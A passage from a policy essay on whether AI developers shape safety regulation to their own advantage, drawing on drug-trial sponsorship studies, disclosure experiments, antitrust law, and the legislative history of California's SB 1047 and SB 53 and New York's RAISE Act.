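The third premise is too strong, because the EU and California can already penalise developers that break their laws. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) also reported that worries about cyberattacks had pushed Trump administration officials into improvised regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

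A more accurate premise is that in the United States no outsider both routinely reviews a developer's judgement before release and has the power to reverse it. The White House Accord does not change this. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. The weaker premise still supports the critics' case, because occasional intervention by worried officials is a poor substitute for a regular check.

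### What drug trials show

Medicine has the most evidence on whether financial interests distort technical judgement, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

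Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and on conclusions as low. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often. Yet sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of method and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so a regulator who checked only whether the company followed good procedure would have missed the bias.

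Company-funded trials may report better results simply because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in just one of the three with other funding. Across the whole data set, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

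Oostrom found that sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar doses, lengths and patients. Most of the difference in their results arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The effect was smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although other things about medical research changed in the same period.

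Oostrom's findings complicate the claim that sincere people judge badly under pressure. Most of the measured effect could arise from a company publishing some results and not others, without any scientist misreading a result. Similarly, an AI developer might run several tests for a dangerous capability and report only the reassuring ones. Requiring developers to register tests beforehand and report all of them might fix much of this problem while leaving every decision with the company.

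*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal studies, found that these cholesterol drugs appeared less effective in studies sponsored by industry, perhaps because companies want accurate answers before they spend heavily on human trials. Favourable conclusions were still more common in the industry-sponsored studies (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though a difference that size could be chance. An AI developer likewise has good reasons to want accurate tests while it is still training a model. The pressure for favourable results is probably greatest later, when the company has a finished product and a launch date.

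### Whether disclosure is enough

Requiring developers to declare their interests, so that others can allow for them, would be less burdensome than outside control. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation gives the details. The experimenters assigned 147 students to be either advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined six jars, which held $18.16 on average, and suggested a value for each. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and then guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Some estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses saw a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser earned money.

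| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser gains from high guesses, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers exaggerated their private estimates by about $7 when the estimator knew about their incentive, and by about $3 when the estimator did not. Estimators who saw the disclosure moved further from the advice, but not far enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was close to the true average only because they guessed too high on some jars and too low on others. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected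 and felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both mechanisms further.

The students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators closer to the truth. This is why an undisclosed conflict did no measurable harm in the bottom row. Cain therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh and keeping each adviser and estimator paired for four rounds. People who read the disclosure discounted the advice significantly, but he reports a similar effect on what advisers and estimators earned.

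The coin experiment is weaker evidence of sincere bias than critics of AI companies might hope. Advisers could earn extra for accurate private estimates, and those estimates were only about a dollar higher when they had a reason to want high guesses, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the most part, they knew roughly what the jar was worth and told the estimator something else. The experiment is good evidence against relying on disclosure, but the research on small gifts that the National Academies committee reviewed is more relevant to unconscious bias.

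Evidence on disclosure from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a Massachusetts disclosure law that reduced doctors' prescriptions of several kinds of drug, and a federal law that had little effect on average payments from drug companies but concentrated the money on fewer doctors. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that disclosure helped in some experiments, but argue that it works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

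Legislators have advantages that the students lacked, such as staff, time and rival lobbyists who will point out exaggerations. They still have to decide how much to discount what they are told. For example, a note under Wheeler and Baer's article discloses that Google, Amazon and Meta donate to Brookings. Readers learn of a possible conflict but not how to adjust for it. In this case, Wheeler and Baer argue for stricter control of the donors.

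### How much of the decision to move outside

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a fifth, that giving an outsider part of the decision would improve it. The outsider can improve the decision without being a better judge than the developer. Suppose a developer would wrongly approve 10 of every 100 dangerous models and an outside reviewer would wrongly approve 20. If both must agree before a release, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 2 of the 100 get through. Requiring both to agree also delays more harmless models. If the developer would wrongly hold back 10 of every 100 harmless models and the reviewer 20, and these mistakes are also unrelated, 28 of the 100 are delayed.

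Review helps only if the reviewer and the developer make different mistakes. If the reviewer learned the job at the developer, uses its tests and misses every dangerous model it misses, the public gains only false reassurance. This is a reason to prefer reviewers the developer did not choose, but they must also be competent.

Some of the independence could come from inside the company. Caputo proposed that OpenAI's board be required to ratify appointments to its safety group, that the group's members be protected from dismissal, and that a separate fund pay for their work. He modeled this on agencies such as the Federal Reserve. These changes would be fairly cheap and would make it harder for a chief executive to pick a compliant group. Caputo still wanted external regulation, partly because the board dispute had shown how ineffective formal powers can be.

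Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all accept outside testing before release, according to Axios, so their remaining disagreement with the critics is mostly about what happens after a bad result. If the main danger is that developers report only the reassuring tests, an outside tester with full access and a right to publish could largely address it. But the tester needs the power to block the release if the danger is that a company will release a model despite an alarming result.

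## The case that safety rules protect the largest developers

Other critics would worry about a regulator with the power to block releases because they fear that the largest developers will help write strict rules that only those developers can afford to follow. The American Conservative's opinion article *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* accepts that Amodei may mean well but predicts that onerous regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle".

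In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) gives a more general reason for the fear. A law about one technology can bring large gains to a few established companies, which therefore lobby hard over its wording. The burden on everyone else is spread so thinly that few people bother to object. Dickinson would leave AI mostly to the general law on fraud, negligence and contracts.

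### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company gains from an expense because its competitors find it harder to bear. Suppose a safety law makes every developer spend $20 million a year on tests, auditors and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. For one with revenue of $50 million it is 40%, and that developer would probably have to raise its prices, sell itself or close. The large developer may then win customers from smaller ones. If its sales rise by 1%, or $200 million, and it keeps 30% of that as profit, it earns an extra $60 million, which is $40 million more than the law costs it.

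Strict oversight could cost more than that. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or four times the small developer's revenue, though evaluators at a small company would presumably cost less.

But the example assumes the law covers both companies. California's act puts its heaviest duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table applies the revenue threshold to the $20 million cost and assumes that every developer listed has trained a model above the computing threshold.

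| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% of revenue | None |
| $400 million | 5% | None |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the threshold, no company pays more than 4% of its revenue, and start-ups are better off than if the law covered nobody, because only their large competitors pay. Developers below the revenue line still have some lighter duties, such as publishing a report on a new model. The drawbacks are that a company about to pass $500 million in revenue has a reason to stay just below it, and a small company with a dangerous model escapes the strictest rules.

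The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer earns. Only rich companies could afford that much computing at first, but the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects fixed thresholds to catch smaller firms over time. If a training run of that size costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years, it will cost $25 million four years later. The European Commission can raise the threshold, but it must do so in time to keep smaller firms from being caught. Ball would rather regulate companies than models, partly because early reasoning models were clearly at the frontier but fell below many computing thresholds.

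Large developers might be even happier with a rule that binds only the firms that adapt their models for particular uses, such as medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist firm then adapts it. In the model, a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe, whereas suitable standards for both firms can make it safer and better than it would be with no regulation. This theoretical result doesn't show how often such rules backfire in practice, but it suggests that regulating large developers and sparing small firms, as California does, is better for safety than the reverse.

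### The dispute over open-weight models

Revenue thresholds do less for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, change and run on their own computers. These models are often cheaper to use than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many come from China. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, described the competitive worry in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

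Von Thun thinks that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine. But OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while looking to raise money from the public, and he doubts there is much to stop their customers from leaving. In September, Mozilla, which makes open-source software and so also has an interest in this, estimated that the best open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Von Thun fears that the companies will use safety to decide who may compete, and warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". He still supports strong rules, including obligations like those in the EU's AI Act and competition rules that stop AI companies locking customers in.

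Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown suspicious, since they came as Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price. She thinks the companies are worried about both safety and sales.

A safety rule could shut out open-weight developers even if it added no paperwork costs. If a law required every developer to watch for dangerous requests and cut off the users who make them, OpenAI could comply because its models run on computers it controls. A developer that has published its model's parameters generally couldn't, and Ball notes that users can often remove the model's safeguards with very little computing power.

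This is also why the safety worry is reasonable. Catherine Flick, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that people already distribute versions of open models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Some defenders say these versions help security researchers, but Flick thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of frontier open models probably still outweighed the additional risks, though he warned that this could change.

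The value of banning a new open model depends mainly on how much the model adds to what criminals can already do. If equally capable models are already available for download, the ban prevents little harm and mainly protects the sales of companies with closed models. If the new model would be the first to help an amateur make a biological weapon, a ban could save many lives, even though OpenAI would profit from it. A ban that applied only in the United States would prevent much less harm if a Chinese developer released a similar model a few months later.

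Companies that release open models have used the same kind of argument for their own benefit. Yew and Judge (2025) note in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and that the final law contains a partial exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open models in SB 1047.

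### Immature tests as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge focus mainly on how technical safety work can help companies keep rules voluntary. They use the term "anti-regulatory AI" for technology that protects people, or claims to, while reducing what the law demands of its maker. Encryption is one of their examples. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages protects their privacy, but also saves itself the cost of handing messages over to investigators.

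Developers can also use safety tests in two ways. They describe their tests as rigorous enough to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards under a voluntary safety framework. But when legislators want to make such rules compulsory, developers say the science of testing is too young. Amodei wrote about SB 1047 in 2024 that this "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also help pay for outside research on testing, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific while legislation is delayed.

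Yew and Judge make a related point about alignment methods in which one AI system supervises another. If a company presents safety as automatic, regulators may overlook the people who do much of the work, and it becomes harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

They do not claim that these techniques fail to protect people. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' statements, which do not establish that any particular law would otherwise have been stricter. The two claims about testing are compatible, since a test may be good enough for a policy that a company can revise next month but not for a law that may last ten years. The argument for waiting becomes a problem when nobody says how good the tests must be before legislation can start. Anthropic, at least, stopped waiting in 2026, when it asked for binding rules.

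### Permission to slow down together

The proposal that developers slow down together has revived the charge that they are forming a cartel, this time in the legal sense. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts won't consider any justification for them, and these usually include agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

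Safety may not be a good defence even if a court does weigh the benefits. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never dealt with the companies, but a company could spend years in court before learning whether its safety defence would succeed.

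The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. If each decides for itself whether to stop after its model fails a test, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact to stop together carries the most risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still hold up another's product. A prosecutor would use the same commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause work to prove an illegal agreement.

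Reports differ on how broad an antitrust exemption AI developers want. Amodei requested "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that those conversations would cover joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). OpenAI's Lehane, however, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

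Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Together, the two harm competition more than either would alone. If three developers agree to delay their new models, a fourth can normally take their customers by releasing a better one. If the three have also obtained rules that the fourth cannot afford to follow, their agreement is much more likely to hold.

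Much useful cooperation between developers is probably legal already. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which US antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. Developers could make a similar case for telling each other about a newly discovered weakness, but agreements on release dates would be much harder to defend. New guidance from the agencies would help, though it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

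Khan objects in *Slippery slop* that under Amodei's plan the government would do little except grant the exemption and negotiate with China. This again overlooks the binding rules he wants. She would rather break up the largest AI companies, whereas an exemption would bring them closer together. But she wants to use existing law, which someone has to enforce, and she doubts that the current FTC will. She told WBOI (*Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026) that it was hard to believe the agency would seriously investigate chief executives who have private lunches with the president.

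Her objection applies more strongly to a private agreement than to a slowdown in general. Felstead notes that if Congress required developers to stop at a specified level of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The companies would not need an exemption, and legislators would choose the limit. He sees no sign that Congress is about to do this.

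### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball also worries about capture but concludes that a central government regulator would make it worse. He expects AI companies to influence such a regulator even without corruption, because officials who know much less than the companies will find it hard not to defer to them.

An industry can also lobby for the regulator it prefers. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency tycoon, urged Congress to put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in charge of digital assets. A Los Angeles Times columnist argues that he chose it because it was underfunded and overworked, while the Securities and Exchange Commission was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency. The columnist fears that CAISI, OpenAI's preferred overseer, could likewise end up serving the industry.

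Ball thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against new competitors in recent decades. He also expects pressure from professions that AI threatens, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and bankers. A single powerful regulator would give them all one place to seek rules that slow AI down. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. But his example of this kind of rule is a bill in the Nevada Senate, so legislatures are evidently open to the same pressure. An agency that dealt only with catastrophic risks would also have less to offer these professions than the general-purpose regulator Ball has in mind.

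Ball proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models. Ball expects these bodies to adopt new technology faster than an agency could and to depend less on Congress for money. He points out that Congress underfunded the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties supported its work.

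A scheme that protects certified developers from lawsuits could favour large companies. If certification costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford it, while a company with $50 million can't. Basing fees on a company's size would reduce this advantage, but small companies would still have to pay for the engineers and records that certification requires.

### Whether the warnings are commercial

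Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic's June proposals would bring new accusations that it was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion is understandable, since a company that calls its model dangerously capable is also telling customers that the model is capable. This commercial motive doesn't make the warnings false, but it is a good reason to give less weight to the company's word and more to evidence that others can check. The July attack on Hugging Face is such evidence, since it affected another company's systems.

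Many of the people who warn about AI have no stake in a developer. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has warned that AI could cause human extinction. Others have given up jobs at AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Their departures are good evidence that the fear is sincere, though they could still be wrong about the danger.

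Large developers do not welcome every strict rule, as their opposition to SB 1047 showed. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that the bill would have imposed only basic documentation and review duties, and only on the largest AI companies. The Los Angeles Times counters that AI companies support regulation only when they have designed it. This could be true, but it is hard to test because it would explain both their support and their opposition.

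A more informative test is whom a company's proposals would burden most. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei says that the effect of regulation depends on its content and that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. A developer's support for a $500 million revenue threshold counts against the charge of protectionism, because the threshold spares the start-ups that a protectionist would want to burden. Support for restrictions on open-weight models strengthens the charge, unless the developer can show that those models give criminals dangerous capabilities they could not easily get elsewhere.

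## How far developers have shaped AI rules

A developer can ask for a rule and get it without having caused it. Carpenter and Moss therefore set three tests for any claim that an industry has captured a rule. The claimant must say, specifically enough to be proved wrong, what the public interest required. They must show that the rule moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

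Historians of railway regulation have often accepted weak evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while doing very little supervising. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only what one interested observer predicted. A leaked email in which an AI lobbyist boasted about a bill would be weak evidence for the same reason. A rule that merely suits an industry also proves little, partly because, as Carpenter and Moss add in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), officials may have good reasons to give weight to a firm's circumstances.

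The first test is probably the hardest for AI. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests using the statute's intent as a benchmark, so that an agency is captured to the extent that industry has pulled it away from what the legislature wanted. This works for an agency applying an existing law but helps much less when the dispute is about what a new law should say. Coglianese adds in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends on their values and on what they assume would have happened otherwise. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, so a failure to prove capture does not show that none occurred.

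### What policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
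| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives make their case at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money and computing power influence what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |
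| Donations and gifts | Companies or their backers give to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies slow down the bodies that write standards | 1 |

Agenda-setting can be subtle. One interviewee thought that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's safety framework had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Another, a former congressional staffer, said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where officials who lack the companies' data tend to lose.

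Most interviewees nevertheless did not think that companies had captured US AI policy. The majority shared Sanders's worry that capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than Gomez's. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted this was happening. One of the two reasoned that developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business, a much weaker reason now than in early 2024.

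The counts measure how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how far it changed any rule. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random and left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews predate the large election spending of 2026, so the low figure for donations is out of date.

### What the news reported

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". It reports 249 instances across 100 news articles, with at least one in 89 of them.

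Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared with each other because it dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation from three periods around international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% of the first set and 5% of the Reuters stories. Anyone who took the first set as typical would greatly overestimate how often the press reports lobbying. But the Reuters figure may understate how much lobbying there is, since most of it happens in private.

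Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to catch missed evidence, but the initial disagreement suggests that another pair of readers might have reached a rather different total.

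Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. They count a chief executive's complaint that regulation stifles innovation, the most common argument in their sample, as an instance of capture whether or not any legislator listened. The 249 instances therefore don't fully support their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The study is more useful as a list of what to look for.

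### What companies told federal agencies

When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a public file called a docket, where anyone may comment. Some scholars fear that companies can submit so much technical material that they control what the agency knows, which is called information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea on 40 dockets about AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

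The researchers began with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates and submissions under two pages, most of which came from individuals. They used an AI model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664, then compared types of commenter across comments of the same length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 1.7 to 3.3 |
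| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 1.3 to 3.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.5 to 0.8 |

Businesses were also no more likely than most other commenters to cite their own work. A group of 38 organisations of several kinds, out of 779 commenters, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture.

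This is good evidence that companies are not overwhelming agencies with references. It is weaker evidence about information capture overall, because a comment can be long, technical and hard to check without citing anything. Companies also seem to leave some of the citing to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed anything, since many of the dockets have not led to a rule. They review studies of other federal rules, which found that business comments influenced the final text more than other groups' comments did.

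The three studies are more consistent than they first appear. The experts thought companies had most influence early on, over which questions came up at all, and an agency invites comments after it has decided what to ask. Information overload came up in only one interview, and Tran and colleagues found little sign of it. Companies' habit of withholding information came up in nine, and a company that withholds information would presumably submit comments with few sources. The newspaper study covers a third kind of activity, what companies do and argue in public.

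None of the three traces a rule from first draft to final text, so none can meet Carpenter's second and third tests. The evidence on the California and New York frontier AI laws comes closer to meeting them, because successive drafts and some of the companies' letters are public.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. A later version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

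In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It mainly asked that the state not punish a developer before any harm had occurred, unless the developer failed to write, publish or follow a safety plan, lied about the plan, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. The following month a committee of the state Assembly passed a heavily amended version. Wiener, the bill's author, said that it addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, which is direct evidence of their influence.

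| Clause in the earlier draft | What legislators did | What developers had asked | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: a new state agency for frontier models | Dropped it and gave some of its work to an existing agency | Anthropic wanted it gone | The committee's job is to control state spending |
| SB 1047: criminal liability for perjury in safety statements | Replaced it with civil penalties | Anthropic wanted it gone | Start-ups and investors had objected too |
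| SB 1047: fines before any harm | Limited them to cases of actual harm or imminent threat | Anthropic asked for something close to this | Legislators may have wanted to spare developers fines for paperwork errors |
| SB 1047: checks on customers who buy very large amounts of computing power | Kept them | Anthropic wanted them gone | None needed |
| SB 53: yearly outside audits from 2030 | Dropped them | Trade groups opposed the bill | Fear of another veto; a shortage of qualified auditors |
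| RAISE Act: ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped it | Trade groups opposed the bill | The governor wanted a law close to California's |
| RAISE Act: fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Cut them to $1 million, then $3 million | An Anthropic co-founder had criticised the size of the fines | California's limit is $1 million |

Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing in a letter that the federal government should deal with the security risks of frontier AI and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision in its letter.

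Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, but so had some academics and members of Congress, and Newsom's stated reasons mostly differed from OpenAI's. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. These objections could justify a broader law. The public record does not show whether they were his real reasons or a convenient way to reject a bill that an important local industry disliked.

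Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. In a June 2025 report, they favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment. Wiener built much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law does not ban the release of dangerous models or allow the state to order a shutdown. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a safety framework, breaks its own framework, makes false statements about it or fails to report a serious incident. Under SB 1047, the first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

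The bill looks much like what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, and Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. The company may have persuaded legislators, but a disclosure law was also the obvious thing to try after a veto, and the expert report gave an independent reason for one.

The deleted audit clause is a better candidate for regulatory capture. The expert report's recommendation of third-party assessment is a rough guide to the public interest, and the deletion moved the bill away from it and towards the industry's position. But trade groups opposed the whole bill, which doesn't prove that their pressure removed this clause, and the report did not call for the exact audits in the draft.

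Developers also lost some arguments. OpenAI had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers or made a testing agreement with the federal government. SB 53 more narrowly allows state officials to accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, had worked in the technology industry. Like SB 1047, the bill required developers to publish safety plans and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and that fines of millions of dollars for technical violations could threaten smaller companies. Bores answered that the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million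 on computing power for training.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban, reduced the fines and replaced the spending threshold with annual revenue above $500 million, as in California. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. New York also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

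Most of these changes suited developers. They also gave companies two similar laws instead of two different ones, which a governor could reasonably want even without lobbying. The revenue threshold addresses Clark's concern about smaller companies by exempting nearly all of them.

In both states, developers asked for weaker enforcement and usually got some of what they asked for. Dropping a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models harmed the public if the ban would have served it, but may have been sensible if officials could not yet have judged which models were unreasonably dangerous. Either way, both states ended up with new legal duties, so any capture here was weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

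### The fight over state laws

Companies that dislike state laws can also ask Congress to override them, known as preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state AI rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Large technology companies and investors supported the ban, while Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

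Supporters tried again late in the year through the annual defence bill and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' federal broadband money at risk. Birhane and colleagues describe an order by the administration as banning state AI regulation. This overstates what an executive order can do, because only Congress or the courts can set aside a valid state law.

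The case for preemption is that complying with 50 different laws could be very expensive, especially for small companies. The laws in California and New York suggest that the cost is still modest for frontier developers. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet the usual deadline in both states. The problem becomes serious when two states impose incompatible requirements, or when dozens of states each require their own tests and paperwork.

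What replaces the state laws matters most. A federal law with the same duties and a better-staffed regulator could leave the public safer, but one that cancelled the state duties without replacing them would shift policy towards the industry and clearly meet Carpenter's second test. OpenAI and Anthropic now both say they want federal duties in exchange for giving up the state ones, though Anthropic insists that the federal duties be at least as strict. The Senate vote shows that technology companies do not always get what they want from Congress, at least when a proposal is this blunt and this visible.

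### Election money

After the Senate vote, investors and executives who wanted a single national framework turned to elections. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. A rival network, Public First, backs candidates who want stricter rules. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* identifies preemption as a key dispute between such groups. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

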